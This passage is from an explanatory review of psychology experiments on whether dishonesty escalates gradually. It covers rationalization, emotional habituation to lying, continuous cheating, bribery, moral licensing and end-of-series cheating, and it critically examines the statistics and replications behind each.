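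Mulder and van Dijk took a more direct approach in three experiments, making people rationalize and then seeing what they did next. In the first, 373 people imagined splitting a €40 dinner bill four ways on a business trip to China. Some imagined claiming back the €10 they had paid, and others imagined claiming the full €40. The researchers then had each person argue in writing either that claiming the whole bill would be fine or that it would not. Finally, participants imagined a similar dinner in Jordan and rated, from 1 to 7, how inclined they would be to claim the whole bill.

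People who had written excuses were about 1.1 points more inclined to overclaim than people who had written objections. This supports the idea that rationalization plays a causal role, but writing objections may have produced part of the gap by making people more honest, and without a neutral group the experiment couldn't measure how much. Writing excuses also had just as much effect on people who had imagined claiming honestly the first time. So in this experiment rationalizing made people more willing to do wrong in general, and there was no sign that it specifically led from one violation to the next. Mulder and van Dijk concluded from all three experiments that rationalization does cause people to continue and escalate their violations, mainly when being moral matters less to their sense of who they are. But their first experiment measured intentions in an imaginary situation, and its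 second opportunity to overclaim was much like the first, so it provides little evidence about whether excuses lead people to commit worse violations.

### Thinking about what could go wrong

Study 4, with 207 participants, tested a way to prevent the effect. According to regulatory focus theory, people sometimes pursue a goal by looking for gains and sometimes by guarding against losses and mistakes. The second state is called a *prevention focus*. To induce it, Welsh and colleagues gave one group a word-completion exercise that used words such as "secure" and "vigilance", then asked them to write down an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it. The comparison group saw neutral words and described ordinary situations from work or life.

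Ou and colleagues report that people with a prevention focus cheated significantly less than the comparison group and showed no slippery-slope effect. Welsh and colleagues concluded that vigilance stops people from making the small excuses that larger ones depend on.

The exercise could also have reduced cheating simply by making people think about getting caught, since they had just spent several minutes thinking about a dreaded outcome. It would then reduce cheating in any condition. To show that a prevention focus interrupts the gradual path in particular, a study must find that the exercise reduces cheating more in the gradual condition than in the abrupt one. Even this result can mislead when few people cheat in the abrupt condition to begin with. If the exercise halved cheating in both conditions, from 40 to 20 percent in the gradual one and from 10 to 5 percent in the abrupt one, the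 drop in percentage points would be four times as large in the gradual condition, even though the exercise worked equally well in both.

The timing of the exercise might also matter. The researcher Shu Zhang proposed that people with a prevention focus are more likely to repeat an earlier unethical act, because they prefer the status quo and the act has become part of it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* discusses this work and calls the evidence for a slippery slope mixed. Both ideas could be true if a prevention focus deters people who haven't yet cheated but makes those who have cheated more likely to do it again. If so, a manager who warns employees about risks after they have started padding their expenses might achieve little or make things worse. Welsh and colleagues' exercise came before the chance to cheat, so their results don't show how it would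 affect people who had already cheated.

Welsh and colleagues drew partly on a 2011 paper by Francesca Gino and Joshua Margolis for the link between a prevention focus and honesty. That paper is not one of the four in which Harvard found misconduct.

### A moral reminder that did not work

A better-known exercise of this kind has not held up. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked some students to write down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others to list ten books they had read in high school. All the students then worked on matrices like those in Welsh and colleagues' Study 1. Among students who kept their worksheets and could therefore cheat, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 matrices on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Students who had to hand in their worksheets solved about 3.1 whichever list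 they had written, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment with a procedure that the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 laboratories. Among those who could cheat, students who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more matrices than students who had listed books, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The largest reduction in that range is only about 6 percent of the original reduction of 1.45 matrices.

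When many laboratories tested the exercise of recalling commandments, the effect disappeared. This doesn't refute Study 4, because planning how to avoid a feared outcome is a different exercise. But both exercises take a few minutes of writing and are supposed to change how people behave in a cheating task straight afterwards, so a single study of 207 people is weak support for the one in Study 4. If Welsh and colleagues divided their participants evenly among the four combinations of condition and exercise, each combination had about 52 people.

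The replication also removes one of the best-known pieces of evidence for a theory behind the slippery slope, though the theory may still be right. Mazar, Amir and Ariely had argued that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, an idea tested by the Ten Commandments experiment. The theory suggests that small lies are especially tempting because they threaten a person's self-image least.

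### Has anyone repeated the four studies?

There is no known independent direct replication of Welsh and colleagues' experiments. Reeck and Ariely used the original data from Studies 3 and 4, so their results can't show whether the effect would appear in new participants. Wu and colleagues collected new data but had no gradual and abrupt conditions. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, by Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, reports four bribery experiments that did compare gradual and abrupt opportunities, and corruption was more severe when the opportunity came abruptly.

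A direct replication would be cheap, since the dots task needs only a computer and small sums of money. Researchers would need about 160 people in each group, compared with the original 46, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap half as large as the one in Study 3 (12 people versus 3). To find out whether the gradual increase matters, they would need a third group of the same size, with the early chances to lie spread evenly.

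## 2016 to 2025: repeated dishonesty and emotional habituation

Welsh and colleagues thought that small lies lead to larger ones because people find excuses for them. Another explanation is habituation, in which the discomfort of lying fades with each lie and so restrains people less. In 2016 Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot reported two experiments on this idea, the first of which included brain scans. Their task let each lie vary in size, so they could measure severity as well as frequency.

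Earlier research gave some reason to think that feelings restrain cheating. In 1964 Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané reported that students who responded to a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who took a placebo. Counting only those who responded weakens the comparison, because they may already have differed from the others.

### Advice about a jar of pennies

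Each participant met a partner, who was really an actor, and took the role of adviser. The adviser saw a large photograph of a jar of pennies for three seconds and recommended an estimate of their value to the nearest pound. The partner supposedly saw a smaller photograph for one second, received the advice and submitted an estimate for them both. Garrett and colleagues told the adviser privately that every jar held between £15 and £35, and that the pay rules would sometimes change without the partner knowing.

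Advisers in the first experiment completed four blocks of 60 trials. Each block had its own pay rule, and the order of the blocks varied from person to person.

| Block | The adviser earned more if the estimate was | The partner earned more if it was | Average dishonesty | Trend over 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | accurate | accurate | used for comparison | none calculated |
| Adviser gains, partner loses | too high | accurate | £7.11 | rising |
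| Both gain | too high | too high | £12.84 | rising |
| Partner gains, adviser loses | accurate | too high | −£0.16 | no reliable change |

The researchers calculated dishonesty by subtracting a person's average advice about a jar in the baseline block from the advice they gave about the same jar. In an example from Garrett (2017), *How the brain adapts to dishonesty*, someone who recommends £25 for a jar they had estimated at £20 is dishonest by £5. This method accounts for people who are bad at judging jars. But it can't show that any single overstatement of £1 or £2 was a lie, because people don't judge the same jar identically each time.

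The design also made it unlikely that people lied more because they wanted ever larger rewards. The sum at stake varied at random from trial to trial, advisers never learned what it was or how they had done, and they believed that one randomly chosen trial would determine their pay. (In fact everyone received a fixed amount.)

Among the 55 people in the first experiment, lies grew over the block when the adviser stood to gain, whether or not the partner lost. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016), a commentary published alongside the experiments, describes the increase as small but gradual. The reported correlations between trial number and dishonesty, .66 and .83, make it look larger because Garrett and colleagues calculated them after averaging all 55 people's lies on each trial, which removes most of the variation between people. If trial number explained only 1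 percent of the variation in each person's lies, averaging 55 people could still produce a correlation of about .6.

In the second experiment, 25 new participants could lie to benefit themselves without affecting their partner, or to benefit their partner without affecting themselves. Half of the blocks rewarded estimates that were too low, so that a general drift towards bigger numbers would not be mistaken for growing dishonesty. Only the self-serving lies reliably grew. They may have had more room to grow, because on average they started close to zero, while lies for the partner started reliably above zero. However, the two starting levels did not differ significantly, and the analysis adjusted for them.

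Few people seem to have planned the increase. When asked about their strategy, nobody in the first experiment described gradually telling bigger lies, and 12 percent described doing so in the selfish blocks of the second. The researchers asked 15 people how much they had lied on the last trial, and according to Garrett their answers were not reliably too high or too low. If people knew how large their lies had become, fading discomfort explains the increase better than a failure to notice it. But with 15 people, only a large error would have shown up.

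### From a brain scan to the next lie

Twenty-five of the participants in the first experiment did the task in a functional magnetic resonance imaging scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that indirectly reflect the activity of brain cells. Garrett and colleagues used Neurosynth, a database of 11,406 imaging studies, to choose which brain areas to examine. They picked areas that are active more often in studies that mention "emotion". These were mostly in the *amygdala*, a pair of small structures deep in the brain.

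Amygdala activity did not reliably decline over the block, and the average response across all trials showed no effect either. But the lies were growing, and the larger amounts could have hidden a weaker response to each pound of dishonesty. The researchers therefore tested whether a lie of a given size went with a stronger signal early in the block than late in it. Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* simplified this finding, describing amygdala activity that was high when people first lied and then declined.

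Each lie was scored by multiplying its size by the number of trials left and dividing by 100. A £5 lie on the first trial scores 5 × 0.60 = 3.0, and the same lie on trial 51, with ten trials left, scores 5 × 0.10 = 0.5. If people habituate, the brain signal should follow this score even after accounting separately for time and the size of the lie. The signal did follow it when the adviser gained and the partner lost (p = .027, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 3 times in 100). It did not when lying cost the adviser money, but people hardly lied in that block, so they had little to get used to. The main brain analysis left out the block in which both gained, where people lied most.

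A second analysis tested whether a fall in the response came before a larger lie. Here is how it works, with invented numbers:

| Trial | Size of lie | Amygdala signal | Signal per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | £5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 12 | £7 | not needed | not needed |

From trial 10 to trial 11, the signal per pound falls by 0.2. From trial 11 to trial 12, the lie grows by £2. For each person, the researchers estimated whether larger falls tended to come before larger increases:

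- fall in response = signal(t−1)/lie(t−1) − signal(t)/lie(t)
- next increase = lie(t+1) − lie(t)

In the block where the adviser gained at the partner's expense, larger falls in brain response predicted larger increases in dishonesty (p = .021). Each fall came before the increase it predicted, so the increase can't have caused it. Across the 25 people, the effect was about half a standard deviation, but with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.9, the true effect could be tiny or large.

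One weakness of the calculation is that the lie on trial 11 appears in both formulas. When that lie is unusually large, the next increase tends to be small, and the signal per pound shrinks towards zero. If the signal is positive, this counts as a bigger fall, so the overlap works against the researchers' finding. If the signal is negative, as it can be when activity drops below its usual level, this counts as a smaller fall, so the overlap works in favor of the finding. Dividing by very small lies also produces extreme values.

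As a check, Garrett and colleagues matched each person's scans with somebody else's behavior and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. More than 95 percent of these mismatched versions failed to reproduce the pattern, so the link seems to depend on the scans and behavior coming from the same person. The check may also rule out the overlap, depending on whether they divided the signal by the scanned person's lies or the other person's.

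### Why the amygdala signal is not a measure of guilt

The amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, including frightening, pleasant and unfamiliar ones. Inferring a particular feeling from activity in a brain region is called *reverse inference*, and it is risky when the region has many roles. The Neurosynth map doesn't solve this problem, because "emotion" covers joy and anger as well as guilt. A fading signal in this experiment could mean less guilt, less fear of being caught, or less excitement about getting away with something.

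Garrett and colleagues presented the emotional interpretation as speculation. They thought excitement was an unlikely explanation because the nucleus accumbens, a region more closely tied to reward, did not show the same pattern. That is some evidence against excitement, but a sample of 25 can easily miss an effect. They found weaker signs of the pattern in the anterior insula, which other researchers have linked to unpleasant feelings.

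Engelmann and Fehr called for stronger evidence linking emotion to growing dishonesty. They suggested tracking bodily arousal during the task, which should decline if the emotional response does, and asking people what they felt and whether they noticed their standards slipping. They also suggested giving participants drugs that make the amygdala less reactive. But such a drug might increase lying from the first trial, just as Schachter and Latané's drug increased cheating on the exam. It would support habituation only if it changed how quickly the lies grow.

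Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the results needed to be replicated in a larger sample, partly to examine the many other brain regions that help produce and regulate emotion. Nobody seems to have published such a replication. Later tests have mostly examined behavior, and their results conflict on whether lying grows with repetition at all.

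### Cheating without a break

Reeck and Ariely (who was also one of Garrett's co-authors) asked whether repeated temptation can lead people to stop being honest altogether. They used the dots task, in which one answer pays ten times as much as the other whether or not it is correct, to look for what they called continuous cheating. A person met their definition by giving the better-paid answer on the last 10 percent of the trials in which it was false, and on every trial between those.

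In the first experiment, 19 of 36 students (52.8 percent) met this definition. Their unbroken runs of better-paid answers began at trial 41 of 100 on average, but one began at trial 3 and another at trial 89. In the second experiment, only 15 of 78 students (19.2 percent) met it. It offered 40 temptations instead of 52 and took place at a different university. The difference between the two rates is too large to be due to chance, so neither rate is a good guide to how common continuous cheating is elsewhere.

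The definition can also include people who never changed. Someone who lies on a random 80 percent of tempting trials throughout has about a one-in-three chance of lying on the last five in a row. In the second experiment, at least one run began on the first trial, so there was no earlier honest period. But cheating at a steady rate like this can't explain most of the first experiment's cases, because the average run lasted about 60 trials, and someone who lied 80 percent of the time would almost never lie that many times in a row by chance.

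The experiments differ on whether continuous cheaters were already more dishonest before their runs of cheating began. In the first experiment, they had initially lied on 29 percent of tempting trials, close to the 23 percent among everyone else, so their behavior seems to have really changed. In the second, the figures were 47 and 18 percent, so the continuous cheaters had been more dishonest all along.

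Each lie in this task earned the same 4.5 cents, so the experiments can show that lying becomes more frequent, as the repetition claim predicts, but not that it becomes more severe.

People also answered faster once they were cheating continuously. The typical response time fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds on tempting trials in the first experiment, and from 0.59 to 0.42 seconds across all trials in the second. Reeck and Ariely infer that people had stopped deliberating and had disengaged morally. But a person who has decided to press the same key every time no longer needs to look at the dots. In the first experiment, responses sped up just as much (from 0.72 to 0.40 seconds) when the better-paid answer was correct, so there was nothing to feel guilty about. The faster responses suggest that people had adopted a rule, but don't show how they felt about it.

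### Showing people their own answers

The third experiment tested a way to prevent continuous cheating. After each trial, 40 people saw how much they had earned so far, and 39 others saw how many times they had answered "left" and "right". Among those who saw their earnings, 45.0 percent ended up cheating continuously, compared with 10.3 percent of those who saw their answer counts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 17 to 53 percentage points.

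Reeck and Ariely think the tally kept people aware of what they were doing. It may also have worried them, since a count of 80 "left" answers and 20 "right" ones looks suspicious. There was no group without feedback, so some of the gap may have come from the running total of earnings, which could have encouraged cheating by keeping people's minds on money.

Answers to a questionnaire after the task fit poorly with the idea that continuous cheaters no longer saw anything wrong with cheating. They rated their own performance as less accurate and less ethical than other participants rated theirs, and they judged a description of continuous cheating about as harshly as the others did. They expected to feel less ashamed if they took a pack of paper from work, which is consistent with habituation. But they may have felt less shame about such things before the experiment, and this was the only reliable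 difference among several questions about taking the paper.

### Choosing to remove the temptation

In the second experiment, the students had an unexpected choice before a final paid round. They could keep the unequal rates of 5 cents and 0.5 cents, or switch to 2.5 cents for either answer, which would remove any reason to lie. With 60 trials favoring the better-paid side, switching would reduce a completely honest student's earnings from $3.20 to $2.50. A student who kept the unequal rates and always chose the better-paid answer could earn $5.00.

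Even so, 44 of the 78 students switched, including 32 of the 47 who had been fairly honest and 5 of the 15 continuous cheaters. In the final round, students who had switched showed no bias towards the side that had previously paid more. Reeck and Ariely suggest that a pause with an explicit choice may help people return to honesty. They acknowledge that causation is hard to establish firmly because the students chose their own payment scheme.

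The students who switched may have been those who most wanted to stop cheating, and they might have cheated less anyway. Equal pay also removed the reason to lie, so answering honestly under it doesn't show that anyone had reformed. The result does suggest that continuous cheating doesn't persist out of habit once the reward is gone. To test the pause itself, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the participants and keep the unequal rates for everyone.

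### Continuous cheating in older data

Reeck and Ariely also searched for continuous cheating in data from earlier experiments. In one, a 2014 study by Sharma and colleagues, 89 people completed four paid rounds of the dots task and played a rigged slot machine before each round. Some won $2.50 every time and the others lost $2.50 every time.

| Share cheating continuously | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
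|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always won (42 people) | 19.0% | 26.2% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Always lost (47 people) | 38.3% | 53.2% | 55.3% | 66.0% |

Most of the increase came from the losers, whose motive for cheating was growing. By the fourth round they had lost $10 and may have felt entitled to recover it. Among the winners, the number who cheated continuously rose by only three between the first round and the last. If repetition alone made people cheat more, the winners should have shown a clearer rise, unless their growing winnings made cheating less tempting.

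In Garrett's scanner data, 52 percent of people cheated continuously when lying helped them and hurt the partner, 72 percent when it helped both, and 8 percent when it cost them money. Advisers could enter up to £99 for any jar, but even those who cheated continuously overstated by far less than that. The same people also cheated continuously in some blocks and not in others, so whatever changes during a block does not seem to make people dishonest in general.

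The last re-analysis covers Welsh and colleagues' Study 3, in which 26.1 percent of the gradual group and 6.5 percent of the abrupt group cheated continuously. Reeck and Ariely report the same pattern in Study 4. They also found that moral disengagement statistically accounted for part of the difference in Study 3. The estimated indirect effect was 0.47, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.22, which only just excludes zero.

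But everyone classified as a continuous cheater had begun their unbroken run of better-paid answers by trial 42, before the researchers measured moral disengagement. In the gradual condition, the excuses may therefore have followed the cheating. The three continuous cheaters in the abrupt condition could not profit from a lie before trial 46, so their runs must have begun with honest answers that were also better paid. Because the definition counts these answers towards a run of cheating, a run can begin before the dishonesty does.

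### Experiments in which lying did not grow

In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) asked people to roll a die inside a cup and report the result, with higher numbers usually earning more. The study mainly tested whether lying takes mental effort, so participants also had to remember strings of letters. Each person reported at least 90 rolls, so the researchers could also check whether people lied more over time. In three experiments with 40, 46 and 66 people, how much people lied did not reliably change.

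In the first experiment, the average report fell slightly, from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second. Honest reports would average 3.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.24 to almost zero, which is evidence against even a small rise.

Reis and colleagues proposed that payment rules might explain why their result differed from Garrett's. They had told people that every roll would count, while Garrett's participants expected payment for one random trial. When every lie adds to the total, people may get used to the reward and care less about earning more, which could cancel out the effect of fading discomfort. Their second experiment tested both rules on the same people. The researchers expected lying to decline when every roll counted and to stay level when only one did. Instead, average reports rose slightly but not reliably from the first block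 to the second under both rules, so the experiment did not support the explanation.

The die-rolling study by Wu and colleagues suggests the opposite, since lying changed differently over time under the two rules. Neither study is large. Payment may matter in some tasks, but it can't easily explain the whole disagreement, because the third experiment by Reis and colleagues also paid for random rolls and found no growth in dishonesty.

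The memory task may have hidden an increase in lying, as Reis and colleagues acknowledge. Remembering letters for a hundred or more trials could have become more of a burden over time, and in the first two experiments people lied less when they had more letters to remember. But the memory task can't explain the results of a much larger study, *Preferences for Truth-telling* by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, which combines data from 90 papers on private die rolls and coin flips, with more than 44,000 participants. In the experiments with repeated reports, up to 60 per person, average reporting did not change with repetition.

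Abeler and colleagues also found that fewer than 1 in 20 people always reported the winning side of a repeated coin flip. Always reporting the winning side is a stricter standard than continuous cheating, which counts only the final stretch, so this finding doesn't directly contradict Reeck and Ariely's rates. The average could also stay unchanged if some people lied more over time and others lied less. Still, strong and general habituation to lying should have raised the average.

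One possible reason for the difference is that some lies are easier for the liar to recognize. Someone who reports a six after rolling a two knows they have lied. An adviser who says a jar holds £24 when it looks like £22 may not be sure, and can raise the figure a little at a time without crossing an obvious line. This is only a guess, because no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of lie over many trials.

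### Habituation and its rivals

Even where lying does grow, the growth may have nothing to do with fading discomfort. Four explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Who should lie more later on | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People who have already lied | Arousal per lie falls before lying increases |
| Learning the task | Anyone who has practiced, honestly or not | The increase disappears after enough honest practice |
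| Boredom | Anyone who has worked for long enough | Careless mistakes also increase, including costly ones |
| Learning that nobody checks | People who see that lies have no consequences | The increase disappears if people are sure from the start that nobody checks |

Boredom is the easiest explanation to set aside in Garrett's experiments, because lies for the partner's benefit did not reliably grow over the same number of trials. Reeck and Ariely's second experiment also counts against boredom, since students who chose equal pay still answered 88 percent of the final round correctly after 200 earlier trials.

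Learning is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Lie to my face*, which used sensors on people's faces to detect lies, found that participants lied 8 percent more on average in the second stage than in the first. The paper links the increase to growing familiarity with the task, but everyone did the stage with money at stake last, so the study can't separate the effect of money from that of experience. In the jar task, advisers had to work out how far they could stretch an estimate. They had more reason to explore this when they would benefit, so learning could increase selfish lies without increasing other lies.

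The same applies to learning that nobody checks. Garrett's advisers received no feedback, but by trial 40 they had told dozens of lies without anyone objecting. People may worry more about being blamed for a selfish lie than for a generous one, so this reassurance could mainly increase selfish lies. *The role of oxytocin on self-serving lying* offers a similar explanation for its results. Participants had three chances to misreport a number, and their reports differed reliably from honest ones only in the third round, among people who had received the hormone oxytocin. The paper suggests that these people had become more certain that no one would detect a lie, but the study did not ask participants how certain they were.

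A better test would randomly assign people to judge 40 jars with or without a reason to lie, then give everyone a reason to lie on the next 20. Everyone would get the same practice and know from the start that nobody could trace their answers. Skin sensors would measure arousal throughout. Habituation predicts that people tempted early would tell larger lies on the last 20 jars than the others, and react less to each lie. Reis and colleagues also recommend measuring skin responses. They point out that if the unpleasant reaction to lying does not fade, there is no basis for the theory that its fading makes dishonesty grow.

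## 2017 to 2025: large violations without small ones, and wrongdoing that shrinks

In 2017 Nils Köbis, Jan-Willem van Prooijen, Francesca Righetti and Paul Van Lange of VU Amsterdam published four experiments on bribery. People were more likely to pay a large bribe when it was the first one available than when a smaller one came before it, the opposite of what Welsh and colleagues had found with cheating. Köbis and colleagues called this route to corruption a steep cliff.

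### A banquet or a vacation

In the first experiment, 86 students each played the chief executive of a construction company. In each of five rounds, they bid against one rival for a contract worth $120,000. Both could bid up to $50,000, in steps of $10,000. A public official gave the contract to the higher bidder and split it equally if the bids tied. The rival and the official were really computer programs.

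A participant who bribed the official received the whole contract after a tie. The maximum bid was $50,000, so someone who did this and always bid that amount would never lose. A tie was worth $120,000 to them, compared with $60,000 to an honest bidder.

The severe bribe was a private vacation for the official, which settled all later ties in the briber's favor. People in the abrupt condition could offer only the vacation. People in the gradual condition could first invite the official to a banquet for a smaller advantage, then upgrade to the vacation later. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* puts the banquet's advantage at a quarter of later rounds, while Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which Köbis and Van Lange co-wrote, puts it at half of later ties. Both routes to the vacation cost the same overall,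 and Köbis and colleagues kept the payoffs constant.

The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the abrupt condition, according to the paper as quoted in Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. If 30 percent of the gradual group had paid for the vacation, an odds ratio of 4.82 would mean that 67 percent of the abrupt group had, and if 10 percent of the gradual group had, it would mean 35 percent. With 43 people in each group and rates of about 30 and 67 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio would run from roughly 2 to 12, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

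The other three experiments had similar results. Study 2 was larger, took place online, and added a third group whose second bribe was milder than the first. Study 3 paid people real money in proportion to their winning bids. Study 4 replaced the computer programs with other participants and raised the stakes. In all four experiments, participants rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so a belief that the vacation was harmless does not explain why they chose it.

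In the gradual condition Welsh and colleagues used, participants faced the full temptation in the last round whatever they had done before. In the bribery game, however, the vacation was an upgrade to the banquet, so people in the gradual condition apparently had to bribe twice to get the full advantage. If 60 percent of people would pay for the vacation directly, then to match that, the gradual route would need, for example, 75 percent to pay for the banquet and 80 percent of those to go on to the vacation. The result is still evidence against the path claim, which concerns how many people end up committing the large violation, but it doesn't show that paying for a banquet made anyone less willing to pay for a vacation.

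### One excuse or two

Köbis and colleagues suggested that one severe act may be easier to justify than two acts in a row, because each further corrupt act "poses another threat to one's self-image" (quoted in Jacobs). Someone who has bribed only once, for example, can call it an exception.

An invented example shows when this would favor the direct route. Suppose that any bribe lowers the briber's self-respect by 3 points, and that its seriousness lowers it by a further 4 points for a banquet or 9 for a vacation. Suppose also that someone who has already paid for the banquet feels only the extra 5 points when upgrading to the vacation, as the idea of a shifting reference point implies.

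- directly to the vacation: 3 + 9 = 12
- banquet, then vacation: (3 + 4) + (3 + 5) = 7 + 8 = 15

The gradual route adds up to more points, because the person has to excuse bribery twice. Someone who tolerates at most 13 points in total can reach the vacation only by going straight to it. Someone who judges each decision separately, and refuses any above 10 points, can reach it only by starting with the banquet. On this account, the slippery slope and the steep cliff could both be real, and which one appears would depend on whether people add up their wrongs or consider them one at a time.

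That may be why Köbis qualified the explanation, telling the Association for Psychological Science that people might be reluctant to bribe repeatedly "especially when the decisions appear in rapid succession". Two bribes a few minutes apart are hard to think of separately, while an official's banquet in March and vacation in November might seem unrelated. Both this and the self-image explanation are conjectures. Scientific American describes the cause as undetermined and suggests another possibility, that a golden opportunity may make people feel they are finally getting what they deserve.

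### Why a first wrong might improve later conduct

The repetition claim assumes that one violation makes the next more likely, but it could also make it less likely. In *moral cleansing*, people who have behaved badly try to make up for it by behaving better. The psychologist Mordecai Nisan proposed a more general *moral balance theory*, in which people tolerate some wrongdoing of their own but correct their behaviour when it moves too far from a level they find acceptable. A person might also stop after one lie without feeling any need to make amends, because a second lie would make it hard to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

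Fear of detection can produce the same behavior in someone with no regrets. An honest person rolling a die has a 1 in 6 chance of a six, but only a 1 in 7,776 chance of five sixes in a row. A cautious cheat who has just claimed two sixes may therefore report the next roll truthfully.

These explanations make different predictions. Someone who wants to make amends should also behave better in unrelated ways, such as giving to charity. Someone protecting their self-image needs only to stop lying. Someone afraid of detection should go back to lying once they are sure nobody can check.

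In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues reported what looked like both cleansing and its counterpart, moral licensing, in which a good act makes people more willing to behave badly. They asked people to write about themselves using flattering or unflattering words, then gave them a chance to donate to charity. Those who used flattering words gave less. Three later replication attempts with larger samples did not confirm the licensing effect.

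The evidence on cleansing is thin and often concerns physical washing. The "Macbeth effect" is the claim that people who think about unethical acts want to wash. *The Relationship Between Immorality And Cleansing* (2018) pooled 15 studies of it and found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations, which was not reliable in independently conducted studies. Even a solid effect on how much guilty people like cleaning products would not show that they treat others better.

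### What remains of moral licensing

Researchers have studied licensing far more than cleansing, and their estimates of its effect have shrunk. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, an early synthesis of 91 studies, estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. But journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates such averages. Kuper and Bott applied two corrections for this bias in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* One reduced the estimate to 0.18, and the other reduced it to slightly below zero.

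The largest recent analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. It found an average licensing effect of 0.21 before any correction. The average was 0.26 in published results and 0.02 in unpublished ones. The effect also depended strongly on whether anyone was watching.

| Could others see what participants did? | Results pooled | People | Effect before correction | Effect after correction |
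|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | about 0 |
| Partly, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation. Someone who has just shown others that they are generous can then be a little less generous without looking bad. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for the observed group comes from only 546 people, and the corrected estimate of 0.51 has an interval from zero to 0.79.

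If they are right, licensing has little to do with most experiments on repeated cheating, because participants in these experiments believe nobody can see what they do. So an honest start should not give them a license to lie later.

The same data allow an indirect test of cleansing, the idea that a bad act makes people behave better afterwards. Some experiments compared people who had done or recalled something good with a neutral group, and others compared them with people who had done or recalled something bad. If cleansing occurs, the gap should be larger in the comparison with the bad group. It was 0.26 there and 0.14 in the comparison with the neutral group, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance, and neither number is corrected for publication bias.

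### The last chance to cheat

In some experiments, cheating rises for a reason unrelated to earlier cheating. In *Cheating at the end to avoid regret*, Effron, Bryan and Murnighan (2015) analyzed more than 25,000 opportunities to cheat among over 2,500 people in four experiments. The odds of cheating were almost three times higher at the end of a series than earlier. If 10 percent of people cheat in an ordinary round, tripling the odds raises the share to 25 percent, not 30.

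In the coin-flip experiments, people flipped a coin at home, reported the result and won a small prize if it landed the right way. Effron and colleagues told some to expect seven flips and others ten. At the seventh flip, both groups had made the same number of flips and differed only in how many more they expected. Habituation and fatigue depend on what has already happened, so neither should make the groups differ at that point.

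But the groups did differ. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat at the End*, people expecting seven flips were fairly honest until the seventh, when two thirds of them reported a win. People expecting ten stayed honest until the tenth. If everyone whose coin landed the right way said so, and a share c of the others lied, then

share reporting a win = 0.5 + 0.5c

A reported share of 66 percent gives c = 0.32, so roughly a third of the people who lost their last flip claimed to have won it.

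A coin flip allows only one size of lie, but in the fourth experiment the size could vary. People hired online reviewed short essays and billed for their time by the minute, unaware that they were being timed. They overstated their time most on what they believed was the last essay, by at least 25 percent according to Scientific American. So dishonesty became both more likely and larger at the end. The workers were responding to the approaching end of the job, though their bills alone might look like evidence of gradual escalation.

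Effron and colleagues think that people cheat at the end because they expect to regret passing up their last chance. They found no support for the alternative explanations that repeated temptation had worn down people's self-control, eroded their moral standards, or made them feel they had earned the right to cheat. The main evidence for regret is a mediation analysis, which can't firmly establish that regret caused the cheating because participants weren't randomly assigned to different levels of it.

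Some participants who expected seven flips got an eighth, and cheating fell again. Kellogg Insight's *Employees Are More Likely to Cheat on Their Way out the Door* (2016) presents this as evidence against the rival explanations, since eroded standards should have stayed eroded. It is good evidence against them but supports regret less clearly, because anyone who expected no ninth flip would have seen the eighth as another last chance. The fall fits regret best if the surprise made participants expect more flips.

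Effron and colleagues add that the effect may appear only in series of fewer than 20 opportunities. It could matter for other experiments on escalation, since many of them are short and compare the last round with earlier ones. When two groups both know they are in the last round, as in a standard test of the path claim, the effect should raise cheating in both and leave the difference between them mostly unchanged. In a study that follows a single group, the effect could be mistaken for escalation.

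### Paying people enough

In Wu and colleagues' die-rolling study, lying rose and then fell when every round counted towards the total. The researchers suspected that people stopped lying because they had made enough money. To test this, they ran two more experiments in which they paid some participants a larger fixed fee. Both experiments again had 20 rounds, all of which counted.

In Study 2, half of 130 students received 8 yuan on top of their winnings, and the other half received nothing extra. In Study 3, each of 128 students first named an ideal payment between 8 and 13 yuan. The researchers then gave half the students 10 percent of their ideal payment and the other half 60 percent.

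| Fixed fee | People | Average number of lies in 20 rounds | Share lying in round 1 | Share lying in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 3.43 | 11% | 22% |
| 8 yuan | 65 | 1.51 | 9% | 6% |
| 10% of ideal pay | 64 | 3.86 | 13% | 28% |
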